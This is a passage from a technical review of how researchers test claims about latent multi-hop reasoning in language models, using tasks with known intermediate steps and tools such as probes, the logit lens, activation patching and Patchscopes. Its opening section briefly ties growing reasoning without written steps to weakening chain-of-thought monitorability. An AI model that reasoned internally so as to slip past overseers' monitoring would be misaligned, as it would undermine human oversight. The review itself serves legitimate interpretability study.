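# Tasks with known intermediate steps as tests of claims about latent reasoning

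## What a known intermediate is and which tools are judged by it

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation inside a language model that the model does not write out as text. In a chain of thought, by contrast, the model writes its reasoning steps before its answer. When a model answers at once, an observer can read only the question and the answer, so anyone who claims that the model went through a particular step needs something to check the claim against. Questions whose intermediate step a person can work out independently provide one such check.

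*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya et al., 2024) uses prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". A person completes this by identifying the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recalling that his mother was Lula. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki et al., 2024) gives models short lists of equations ending in a question, such as "a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3, a = ?". A person works out that b is 5 and then that a is 6.

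Stevie Wonder and the number 5 are known intermediates. A known intermediate is a quantity or entity on the expected route from question to answer; a researcher can compute it from the question alone, and it appears in neither the question nor the answer. Each lookup or operation in such a chain, taking the previous result as its input, is a hop, so both examples have two hops. (In factual questions the usual name for the thing in the middle is the bridge entity.)

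The subject has become more pressing in 2026 because models can now do much more without written steps. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written working that were estimated to take a strong competition student 40 minutes, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The earlier models in the comparison could solve only problems estimated to take about 6 minutes or less. The institute's own report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concludes that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaving models are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without a chain of thought to stronger pretraining and some architecture changes.

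### Three families of task

Composed facts, as in the Stevie Wonder prompt, chain together things the model learned in training. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post from January 2026, gives the example "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The intermediate is 86 and the answer is radon. On such questions, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, answering immediately, got 60% right with two hops and 34% with three; Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. These scores measure how often a model reaches the answer, not whether anything corresponding to 86 occurred inside it. Researchers also have to find out which single facts the model has learned before a wrong answer to the combined question means much, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with arithmetic.

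In multi-step arithmetic, the labels are exact and easy to produce. Kudo and colleagues generated 10,000 problems of each type to train their measuring instruments and 2,000 to test them. They limited every value to a single digit and used no expression in both sets. They could also vary the structure by adding a third equation or one that the answer does not need.

Synthetic algorithmic tasks give the researcher the most control, since the model is usually a small one trained from scratch on an artificial problem. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes a small network that learned to find paths through a tree. The network worked backwards from the goal, climbing one level of the tree per layer, and the intermediates are the nodes along the way. Such a model cannot get the answer from memorised web text, but a finding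 about a tiny network may not carry over to a large one.

### Layers, positions and hidden states

A language model splits its text into tokens (words, pieces of words, digits, symbols) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a hidden state at every token position, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. The hidden states form a grid, with tokens running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Each layer updates the hidden state at a position using information only from that position and earlier ones. The model then converts the top hidden state at the last position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary that it comes next.

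In the equations above, no state to the left of the final 3 can hold the value of b, except as a guess, because the second number to be added has not yet appeared. The number of layers also limits how many sequential steps the model can compute before it must answer. Pan and colleagues report theoretical and experimental results that link the number of latent hops to depth. Writing a token gives the model another pass through the layers with the written result as input, which is a large part of why a chain of thought helps.

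### Three tools on one problem

Suppose a researcher wants to know what the model represents in a middle layer at the final 3 of `a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3`.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from hidden states. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for every combination of token position, layer and variable. Each probe multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant for each of the ten digits, and outputs the digit with the highest total. On the example, a successful probe for b outputs 5 and a successful probe for a outputs 6. The researchers then looked for the earliest position where a probe at any layer got more than 90% of the test problems right.

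On problems of exactly this form, before Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, began to write, the best probe's accuracy was 50.5% for b and 17.9% for a. Both figures rose above 97% once the model was writing its steps. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the model works out the values as it writes, not beforehand. The 17.9% is probably not evidence that the model's states contained a, since five of the nine models they compared scored an identical 17.8%, as would happen if the probe always guessed the most common digit. The 50.5% is harder to interpret, because it is well short of 90% but suggests that the states contain some information about b.

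The logit lens does without training. A model already has a component that turns its topmost hidden state into scores for tokens, and the lens applies that component to a state from further down. Its output is a ranked list of tokens, and on the example a researcher would look for "5" near the top. Yang and colleagues, who credit the idea to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, turned it into a score for a single name:

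recall = log softmax(LayerNorm(x) · W), read off at the first token of "Stevie Wonder"

Here x is the hidden state at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'", LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before its output layer, W is the output layer's matrix, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The number means little by itself, so they compared it with the number for the same name after a phrase that points to someone else, such as "the singer of 'Thriller'".

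The lens picks up only what a state already encodes in the format that the output layer uses. A model could hold 5 in another format, and the list would then be uninformative. A probe finds more because it is trained to decode the state. That training also makes it more prone to false positives, since it learns to use anything in the state that correlates with the label.

Activation patching is an intervention. The researcher runs a second prompt, a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 6, whose answer is 9, and saves the hidden state at the final digit. The researcher then reruns the original prompt, replaces the state in that cell with the saved one, and lets the model finish. If the output changes from 6 to 9, the answer depends on the state in that cell.

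In practice the effect is often partial. Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, grade it by working in the opposite direction. They take a "clean" prompt and a "corrupted" one with a different answer, insert one clean state into the corrupted run, and compute

effect = 1 − D(patched) / D(corrupted)

where D is the average divergence between the next-token probabilities of the clean run and those of the run in brackets. A value of 1 means that the single state brought the clean output back completely, 0 means that it changed nothing, and a negative value means that the output moved further away.

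### Present, computed, used

Three claims about the 5 are easy to confuse. The value is present if some method can decode it from a hidden state. It is computed if the model derived it rather than just carrying copies of the 2 and the 3. It is used if the model's output depends on it.

Probes and the logit lens test whether the intermediate value is present. If they succeed on fresh problems, the value is present and can be decoded. If they fail, the value may be absent or the method may be too weak. A positive control helps to tell these apart by testing the method on a case where the value is known to be present or used, to show that the method can detect it. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) includes one. Its main problems are short stories with two steps of arithmetic, but it also gives the same model bare additions ("What is A plus B?"). On these, a probe reads the units digit of the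 sum with an accuracy of 1.00 at the point where the model is about to output that digit. So if a probe fails on the stories, the reason is not that it cannot read sums at all.

Whether a probe can recover a value and whether the model computed it are separate questions, and papers have often been too quick to infer the second from the first. Kudo and colleagues write that high probe accuracy suggests that the value is "already computed" at that position. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) has a model answer arithmetic problems directly, trains probes for each intermediate result at the last token of the prompt, and treats high accuracy as showing that the model has calculated the step.

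A story from *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* shows the problem with this inference. Maya has 30 stickers, receives 30 more and uses 13. The expected intermediate is 60 and the answer is 47. But 60 is also 47 + 13, so if a state holds the answer and a copy of the last number, the probe could add them to get 60 even if the model never formed it. The 50.5% for b has a milder version of this problem. A state that holds only a copy of the 3 rules out every sum below 3, and a probe can score above chance from that alone.

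Patching is the relevant tool for testing whether a model uses an intermediate value, and readouts are a poor substitute. One of Kudo and colleagues' problem types adds an equation that the answer does not need, such as c = 4 + 5. Before Qwen2.5-7B began writing, the best probe read the unneeded c correctly 43.7% of the time and the needed b 47.7% of the time, so how readable these sums were at that stage had little to do with whether the model needed them. *States Hidden in Hidden States* (2024), which trains probes for running totals in long additions, offers the hypothesis that the first ten layers represent arithmetic content whatever the task is, which would explain this result. One of its test prompts is an instruction to ignore the formula and answer "apple". If a running total formed under that instruction, it would be present, and perhaps computed, without being used.

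Aswal and colleagues argue that, in general, decoding an intermediate from a model does not establish the mechanism the model uses. They studied models trained to reason in vectors instead of words. Earlier researchers had decoded expected intermediates from such models with the logit lens, but Aswal and colleagues found similar patterns in comparison models that lacked the mechanism the patterns were supposed to reveal.

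Patching also has limits, because overwriting a whole hidden state replaces everything in it, including copied digits. In the swap described above, the answer would change from 6 to 9 whether the cell held the sum or held only a copy of its own digit and later layers did the adding. Inserting the saved state from b = 1 + 4, which has the same sum, at the final digit of b = 2 + 3 separates these cases. The answer stays at 6 if the cell carries the sum, but becomes 7 if it carries only its own digit, because later layers then add 2 and 4. The answer also stays at 6 if the cell does not matter, so this test needs the first swap as a positive control.

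An unchanged answer also does not prove that a model did not use a state. Aswal and colleagues point out that models can contain several circuits that produce the same behaviour, so if a researcher disables one, another can still produce it.

### A label for the task and a claim about the model

The problem's construction guarantees that b equals 5, but whether a model passed through 5 on its way to 6 is an empirical question. Because the problem amounts to 1 + 2 + 3, a model could add 1 and 2 first and then the 3, or 1 and 3 first and then the 2. Both routes are two-step latent reasoning and reach 6 without going through 5. A researcher who probed such a model for b and found nothing might wrongly conclude that it had not reasoned.

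The opposite mistake is equally possible with facts. A model might have a shortcut, a direct association from "Superstition" to "Lula" picked up from some page that mentions both, while "Stevie Wonder" is still readable from its states simply because the model associates the song with its singer. The readout would match the label, but the match would not show how the model got its answer. Yang and colleagues expect a model to combine several pathways, from crude matching of words that occur together to real two-step inference. They set out to test how often the two-step pathway operates at all, without assuming that it mainly determines the output.

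## Two-hop factual questions and the entity in the middle

Much of the research on how models chain facts checks the model's intermediate step against the bridge entity. Yang and colleagues, whose song prompts appeared above, did this on a large scale in 2024. They built TwoHopFact, a dataset of 45,595 two-hop prompts, from the public fact database Wikidata. The prompts fall into 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer" and "president of anthem's country". Each prompt has a one-hop partner that names the bridge entity ("The mother of Stevie Wonder is"). They ran the prompts on LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta, at sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

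### One test for each hop

For the first hop, they compared recall scores for Stevie Wonder's name, as described above, using two kinds of comparison prompt. One changes the song, as in the "Thriller" example. The other keeps the song and changes the relation, so that "the singer of 'Superstition'" becomes "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The second comparison is stricter, because a mere association between the song and Stevie Wonder would raise the score in both prompts. By chance, the original prompt would score higher half the time. At the best layer, it scored higher 71% of the time in the smallest model and 78% in the largest when the song changed. The corresponding figures were 63% and 76% when the relation changed.

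The 71% is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from the last of the model's 32 layers, and later tokens can't attend to hidden states from that layer, so a name recalled there can't help the model find the mother. The logit lens at that layer gives the model's prediction for the next word, and "Stevie" may well be a more likely next word after "Superstition" than after "Thriller", regardless of what the sentence is about. The 63% comes from layer 20 and doesn't have this problem.

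For the second hop, they measured whether pushing the recall score up brings the model's answer to the two-hop prompt closer to its answer to the one-hop prompt. They define

consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

where p₂ and p₁ are the next-token probabilities after the two-hop and the one-hop prompt, and H is cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch. They preferred this to accuracy because a model that has learned the wrong mother for Stevie Wonder should give the same wrong name to both prompts. They then nudged the hidden state x at the end of the description in the direction that raises the recall score fastest,

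x̂ = x + α ∇recall(x)

and took the derivative of consistency with respect to α at α = 0. A positive derivative counts as a success. In a model with random weights this happens half the time. In LLaMA-2, at the best layer, it happened for 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts, from the smallest model to the largest. Only the sign counts, so a prompt passes whether the bridge entity matters a great deal to the answer or hardly at all.

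The smallest model passed both tests on 46% of prompts with song changes and 38% of those with relation changes, compared with 25% by chance. If the two tests were independent, their separate success rates would give joint rates of about 45% (71% × 64%) for song changes and 40% (63% × 64%) for relation changes. These estimates are rough because the peaks fall at different layers. The joint figures therefore add little evidence that the two hops happen together in the same prompts.

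The averages hide large differences between question types. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types (23%) passed both tests on more than 64% of prompts when the song or other starting entity changed. The abstract's claim that the model uses the two-step pathway on more than 80% of prompts of certain types is looser, since the 64% threshold comes from 0.8 × 0.8.

Yang and colleagues also found that the first hop got stronger with model size while the second did not, and suggested that this might reflect a fundamental limitation of current architectures or pretraining. Results from later models don't support that suggestion. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions correctly, compared with the 60% given above for Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy is a different measure from consistency, but a fundamental limitation should keep accuracy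 low.

### Patchscopes

The recall score covers only the first token of a name, and only when the state holds it in the format of the output layer. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, got round both limits by having a model put its own hidden states into words. Take the question "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. The procedure is:

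1. Run the model on the question and save the hidden state at one position and layer, say the end of "Imagine" at layer 8.
2. Write a second prompt whose pattern calls for a description. A common one begins "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", continues with similar entries for Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and ends with a bare "x".
3. Run the model on this second prompt and, at a chosen layer, overwrite the state at "x" with the saved one.
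4. Let the model go on writing. If it names John Lennon, he counts as decoded from the saved state.

When the researchers applied this method to "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, the states from the first two layers produced a description of a country in the United Kingdom. Layer 4 produced a description of a royal title, and layer 6 produced a description of Diana herself.

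Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that after the overwrite, the rest of the model keeps computing and can add information that the saved state lacked. A state that encodes only "performer" and "Imagine" might turn into the bridge entity, John Lennon, during the second run, and the readout would then wrongly suggest that the first run had already made that lookup. Nothing else from the original question can enter the second run, so Patchscopes does show that the saved state is enough to get to John Lennon, but not that the model had already got there. In the terms used above, it doesn't separate "present" from "computed".

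### Where the bridge and the answer turn up

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used Patchscopes to look for both hops. They wrote 82,020 two-hop questions and discarded any that a model could still answer with part of the question missing. For each of six open models, they then selected one set of questions the model answered correctly and another where it got both single facts right but the two-hop question wrong. The sets ranged from 172 to 656 questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, went further in its filtering by excluding questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

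They read the states at two positions, the end of the subject ("Imagine") and the last token of the question ("is"). On correctly answered questions in the 32-layer LLaMA 3 8B, they found the bridge entity at the end of the subject 46% of the time, first appearing at layer 8.9 on average. They found the answer at the last token 74% of the time, first appearing at layer 13.5 on average. In all six models, the bridge entity first appears at the subject in an earlier layer, on average, than the answer does at the last token.

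Biran and colleagues infer from this that the lower layers resolve "the performer of Imagine" to John Lennon, the middle layers move that information to the last token, and the upper layers look up his spouse. To test the middle stage, they blocked attention from the last token to the end of the subject, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. They combine this test with two readouts and count a question if any of the three methods detected something, which covers 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions. The share detected by the intervention alone would be more useful.

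Their own numbers also contain a complication. At the last token, in three of the six models, the answer appears before the bridge entity on average. In LLaMA 3 70B the answer first shows up there at layer 30.7 and the bridge at layer 35.2. The two averages cover different subsets of questions, so this is suggestive only. But if the bridge reaches the last token after the answer does, it can hardly be what produced the answer at that position. (The section on two-step arithmetic has a case where a bridge entity is readable at the last token and the output does not depend on it.)

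### Sending the state back down

*Hopping Too Late* attributes the failures to the model finishing the first hop in too high a layer, after which the remaining layers may no longer hold the fact needed for the second hop. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They save a hidden state from a higher layer, rerun the same question, insert the saved state at the same position in a lower layer, and let the model continue. The more developed state then goes through layers the model has already used.

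Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position. The rate was lowest for LLaMA 2 13B and highest for Pythia 6.9B, a small research model.

It is easy to read too much into these figures. Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has up to 496 such pairs. They say the result shows potential and is not a practical method. The percentages lack a comparison with the same number of arbitrary replacements, some of which would also produce the right answer by chance. The finding that previously correct questions stayed at 100% has the same weakness, because a question counts as correct if even one pair leaves its answer intact. The pattern of successes is better evidence than the total. When they back-patched the last token in LLaMA 2 13B, they succeeded most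 often by inserting states from upper layers into lower ones, as the diagnosis predicts.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues had earlier tried something similar on Vicuna 13B. For example, they moved the state for "the company that created Visual Basic Script" onto the last token of "The current CEO of". Accuracy rose from 19.57% to 50%, but the test had only 46 questions, and the best pair of layers was again chosen after the results were known.

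The 2026 post *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* offers a parallel in a much stronger model. It describes GPT-6 Astra as a looped transformer, which runs its states through the same layers more than once. One question leads from Einstein's birth city through a river, a capital and its airport to a chemical element. Astra got it right 20% of the time when answering immediately. Accuracy was 62% when the question named the city, 70% when it named the river and 100% when it named the capital. The post hypothesizes that looping gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers, which is roughly what back-patching does by hand. The evidence is behavioural and covers 24 prompts, so it supports the hypothesis without testing it.

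Running out of layers can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop accuracy rose from 46% to 60% when the question was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300, filler that adds positions but no layers.

### Replacing the middle step

So far the evidence that models use the bridge entity is weak, because most of it comes from readouts. A more direct test is to replace the model's representation of the bridge entity with that of another entity and check whether the answer changes to match.

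In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a two-hop question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers first built an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal components drive which others on one prompt. To make the components interpretable, they trained a replacement for part of the model, made of 30 million "features". Most features are inactive on any given prompt, and many respond to one recognisable concept. The researchers traced how the active features influenced each other and the output, pruned the weak links, and grouped related features by hand.

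In the resulting graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas operates alongside this route.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it against the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave completions that weren't capitals. They then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt to find the features that stood for California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features on the original Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

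This is probably the cleanest single demonstration that a bridge entity is used. It is more selective than overwriting a whole hidden state, since the rest of the state stays in place. It is also one prompt, and the authors are frank about selection: their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. The swaps also took more force when the inserted entity was not a US state. (The Jacobian lens, a newer readout tool, allows swaps of the same kind.)

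In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) made the swap on a larger scale, using Biran and colleagues' questions and two open models. For the prompt "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located ...", they replaced the representation of France at the last token with one of China and checked whether the model answered "Renminbi". This succeeded 85.35% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 97.29% in Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the relation "official currency" with "capital" instead, which should change the answer to "Paris", worked only about 55% of the time in both models.

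The high success rates show that the upper layers can produce the answer when a country is represented at the last token, but not that one is normally represented there. In Qwen, Yao and colleagues could read the bridge entity at that position in only 52.9% of correctly answered questions, far below the 97.29% success rate. Either Patchscopes misses many bridge entities, or the swap often supplies one where the model had been answering without it. This doubt applies less to the Dallas experiment because the researchers traced the Texas features to the output before removing them.

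### When the answer appears first

All of these experiments suggest that the bridge comes first and the answer later. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested that order on longer chains. They ran the models GPT-J-6B and Llama 3-8B on MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops and labelled intermediate facts, and kept the questions on which a model got both the full chain and each individual fact right. They then used Patchscopes at the end of the subject and at the last token to find the earliest layer at which each entity could be decoded. If the model works hop by hop, the first bridge entity should be readable at the subject at an earlier layer than the final answer is at the last token.

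| Model | Hops | First bridge, at the subject (average earliest layer) | Final answer, at the last token (average earliest layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3-8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3-8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3-8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On these averages, the order is reversed in one case out of six, Llama 3 with four hops. Individual questions fit the expected order less well. Among Llama 3 questions where both entities could be decoded, the answer came strictly before the first bridge in 37.2% of two-hop questions, 46.0% of three-hop questions and 69.8% of four-hop questions. Liu and colleagues' statement that they see no inversion with two hops is therefore true only of the average.

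A state at layer 4 can draw only on states from lower layers. So if the readings are right that the answer is present at layer 4 and the bridge doesn't form until layer 5 or 6, the answer did not come from that bridge.

But the readings may be wrong. An "earliest layer" is the first success in many attempts, so a single lucky output can make it too low. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Patchscopes can produce random text from low layers, and that this text often names common countries and cities, which may happen to include the entity they are looking for. If Patchscopes instead misses the bridge for a few layers, that also looks like an inversion.

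To reduce the noise, they discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the question. The inversion for four-hop questions in Llama 3 remained, but the gap shrank from about 1.4 layers to about 0.2. A more direct check would count how often the same entity appears in the readout for questions unrelated to it.

Their explanation is that a model does not follow one route. The lower layers recall many loosely associated facts at once, including facts several hops away, and attention in the upper layers extracts the ones relevant to the answer. They write the probability of the answer as a sum over routes:

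P(answer | question) = Σ P(route | question) × P(answer | route, question)

A model can answer a two-hop question hop by hop or recall the answer directly from the question's wording. On this account, the hop-by-hop pattern that earlier researchers saw is just the most probable route on short questions, and back-patching works because it strengthens recall in the lower layers, not because the second hop had too few layers left.

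To test whether early recall affects the answer, Liu and colleagues added noise to the subject, saved the resulting states, inserted them one at a time into a normal run, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, low-layer states near the end of the question mattered more than states at the subject, and the difference grew with more hops. In Llama 3, they mattered much less than states at the subject. This is a problem for the theory because Llama 3 is the model where the average order flips and the answer seems to appear early, while GPT-J has the conventional average order. Liu and colleagues describe their reading of this early signal as hypothesis-driven, which seems right.

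### Which of the earlier claims hold up

The claim that models often form the bridge entity at the end of its description is well supported. Liu and colleagues also find this, and the entity they decode most frequently at the subject is often the first bridge. The results of the swaps still hold too, since they don't depend on when anything first becomes readable.

The claim that a model looks up the first fact in an earlier layer than the second holds as a tendency for two-hop questions, not as a rule for every question or for longer chains. Some of the best support comes from an experiment in *CaKE* that involves no readout. Yao and colleagues changed facts inside Llama 3 8B with two existing editing methods, ROME, which alters an early layer, and WISE, which alters a late one, and then tested the model on multi-hop questions that used the changed fact. ROME scored 16.66 when the changed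 fact was the first hop and 7.81 when it was the second. WISE showed the opposite pattern, with 49.85 for the first hop and 67.36 for the second. This is what one would expect if the model usually looks up the first fact in an earlier layer.

"Hopping too late" is the weakest of the claims, at least as a general account of failure. In Biran and colleagues' data, the bridge entity appears later on failed questions in four of the six models, by only 0.2 layers in one of them, and slightly earlier in the other two. Yao and colleagues split the failures into two kinds. In the first, the model never completed the second hop from that bridge entity, whichever question led to it. Llama 3 had a readable bridge at the last token in only 17.7% of these cases, where it arrived around layer 21 of 32, which fits the claim. In the second kind, the model could complete the second hop when a different question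 led to the same bridge. The bridge was readable at the last token in 59.8% of these cases, from about layer 10, earlier than on the questions the model got right. Yao and colleagues suggest that the signal was too weak to trigger the second hop.

Yao and colleagues also tested questions that a filter like Biran and colleagues' would exclude, where the model names the right capital even if the prompt leaves out "the country where" and mentions only the Eiffel Tower. They edited the first fact so that the landmark belonged to a different country, then asked the full question again. In about 65% of cases the answer changed to the new country's capital, so in those cases the model had been using the country to find the capital, not recalling a memorised pairing of landmark and capital as is usually assumed.

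## Filtering out questions a model can answer without the middle step

In Yao and colleagues' test with edited landmarks, about 35% of the answers did not follow the change. The edit may have failed in those cases, or the model may have gotten from the Eiffel Tower to Paris without going through France. Researchers who study latent reasoning try to remove questions that allow such a shortcut before testing a model, so that a right answer counts as evidence of two steps.

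### Three kinds of shortcut

SOCRATES, a dataset by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, is probably the most careful attempt to filter out such questions for facts that models learned in ordinary training. They illustrate the problem with a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, and many web pages mention both her and the country, so a model can learn that association and answer correctly without working out the year.

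Other answers are easy to guess from the wording of the question. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year Turid Balke was born. Balke, a Norwegian actress, was born in 1921, so the answer is Albert Einstein. A model might answer correctly without any information about Balke, because Einstein's name probably appears near the words "Nobel Prize in Physics" more often than anyone else's.

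Sometimes part of the subject's name is enough for a model to answer. If the question is about the national anthem of the country where the University of Washington is located, the word "Washington" alone suggests the United States, and it also appears alongside "The Star-Spangled Banner" in many texts.

### How SOCRATES removes them

Yang, Kassner and colleagues built their questions from facts in Wikidata. They dropped questions about the host country of an event in someone's birth year if the person was born in that country or was a citizen of it, which removes the Johansson question. To filter out revealing names, they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to guess the country from the name of the person or university alone, and dropped the question if either model guessed correctly. Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel, passed this test.

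These steps left about 100,000 questions. The researchers then searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora. They dropped a question if any known name for its subject appeared in the same document as any known name for its answer. About 32,000 questions remained. Most of these had a year as the bridge, so the researchers kept only a sample of the year questions, which brought the total to 7,232.

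Models differ in what they can guess, so the researchers checked for guessing during the tests. They gave each model versions of the question with information missing, such as one with "the person" in place of Scarlett Johansson's name. If a model got both the full question and a stripped version right, they excluded the question for that model. They also excluded answers where the model listed several candidates or wrote the bridge entity first, as in "1984, United States".

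Their measure, latent composability, covers only the questions that remain:

latent composability = (both single facts and the two-hop answer right) / (both single facts right)

Suppose a model knows both facts behind 200 questions and gets 50 of the two-hop answers right, but 20 of those 50 are guessable. Removing those 20 questions leaves a score of 30/180, or about 17%. The guessing test removes only questions that the model answered correctly, so it can lower the score but never raise it. The model may have answered some of the 20 by actually taking both steps.

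### Countries and years

Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested 41 models. The best two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had latent composability of 8.4% and 7.6%. But they scored 82.6% and 84.5% when the bridge was a country, and 6.7% and 5.7% when it was a year.

The overall scores therefore mostly reflect the mix of questions. In SOCRATES, 6,975 questions have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country. Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out that a dataset of mainly country questions would have made the same models look much stronger. The country score also covers a narrow range of questions, since 123 of the 166 ask for a national anthem.

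Results on other questions vary just as widely. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, reports that three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters correctly answered 51% to 54% of 213 two-hop MQuAKE questions using their own knowledge. These models are much smaller than the best ones in the SOCRATES tests, so the choice of questions evidently matters a lot.

Missing knowledge can't explain why years are so much harder than countries, since the measure includes only questions where the model knows both facts. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o's score on the whole dataset rose to 92.8%, and the type of bridge made little difference. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to work out the birth year internally, without writing it, did not help, and it scored 6.1%.

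Part of the problem seems to arise at the first hop. In Mistral 7B, a small open model, Yang, Kassner and colleagues decoded the bridge with Patchscopes more often on country questions than on year questions. They suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that facts about countries may appear together more often in pretraining data. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) gives this some indirect support. In its experiments, models could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but for a held-out group of people they failed to answer "What is the birthday of X's friend?" This shows that being able to recall two facts isn't enough for a model to combine them, though it doesn't establish that exposure explains the difference between countries and years.

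### What a search of public text can miss

The developers of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have not published their training data, so the 4.8 billion documents are a stand-in for it. A model may have learned from private text that pairs the subject with the answer, or from synthetic text, generated from a database like Wikidata, that states the combined fact outright. Yang, Kassner and colleagues think this unlikely because latent composability is so low. Their argument is reasonable for the year questions but doesn't apply to the country questions, where the scores are high.

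The search also relies on matching names. One question a model got right asks for the anthem of the country where the Royal University of Law and Economics is based. The university is in Cambodia, whose anthem is "Nokor Reach". A page in Khmer could mention both without containing either name in the form the search looks for.

A more basic problem is that the model might use a different intermediate step from the expected one. Text about the university probably mentions Phnom Penh, and text about Phnom Penh may mention the anthem, so a model could go through the city instead of the country. It would still be reasoning in two steps, but Cambodia would be the wrong label for the intermediate. No search for pairs could detect this, because the subject and answer would never have to appear together.

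In the first of two further checks, Yang, Kassner and colleagues dropped country questions whose subject and answer appeared together anywhere in Google's index of roughly 400 billion documents. Only five models had at least 30 questions left, and their scores fell by a relative 3% on average. So pages on the open web that the original search missed probably don't explain the high country scores.

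They also studied OLMo 7B, a small model whose complete training data are public. They found 110 questions where the model had learned both single facts at some point in training, could not guess the answer, and was never trained on a sequence containing both the subject and the answer. It answered 13 of these two-hop questions correctly at some point, in 12 cases only after learning both facts. This is the strongest evidence against direct association, but it is weak. They checked 557 saved versions of the model, so it had many chances to be right by luck. The order is also weaker evidence than it seems, because if OLMo learned the single facts early, most lucky answers would come later anyway.

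Filtering can also be too strict, since one shared document among billions may have no effect on a model. Yang, Kassner and colleagues found that 85.3% of the questions in an earlier dataset, Compositional Celebrities, had a subject and answer that appeared together in at least one document. That makes a shortcut possible, but doesn't show that any model uses it. They also built a version of SOCRATES without the document search or the tests for guessing and for written intermediates. Composability was about three times as high on this version, but because these safeguards were removed together, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from subjects and answers appearing together.

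Teaching a model invented facts, as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) does, rules out shortcuts from pretraining altogether.

### Sorting questions by internal signs

Another approach is to keep the suspicious questions and look inside the model for signs of a shortcut. Yang, Sun and colleagues, a separate team from the one behind SOCRATES, tried this in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs* (EMNLP 2025).

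They first sorted questions into two groups for each model. A question counted as a shortcut if the model still answered correctly when they masked the subject or one of the relations. It also counted if swapping words for synonyms changed the answer, which suggests that the model had memorised the exact wording. A question counted as latent reasoning if neither test marked it as a shortcut, it had only one correct answer, the model knew both single facts, and the model's chain of thought, when they asked for one, went through the bridge. Of the 4,728 questions for LLaMA-2 7B, 1,878 counted as shortcuts and 328 as latent reasoning, so more than half fitted neither group.

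They then applied the logit lens at the end of the subject and took the 1,000 highest-ranked tokens. They calculated what share of these tokens appears in Wikipedia passages about the bridge entity, after removing common words and word fragments. They call this share the attribute rate, or AR, and calculated it for the answer too. Their classifier compares the two:

ARR = log(AR(bridge) / AR(answer))

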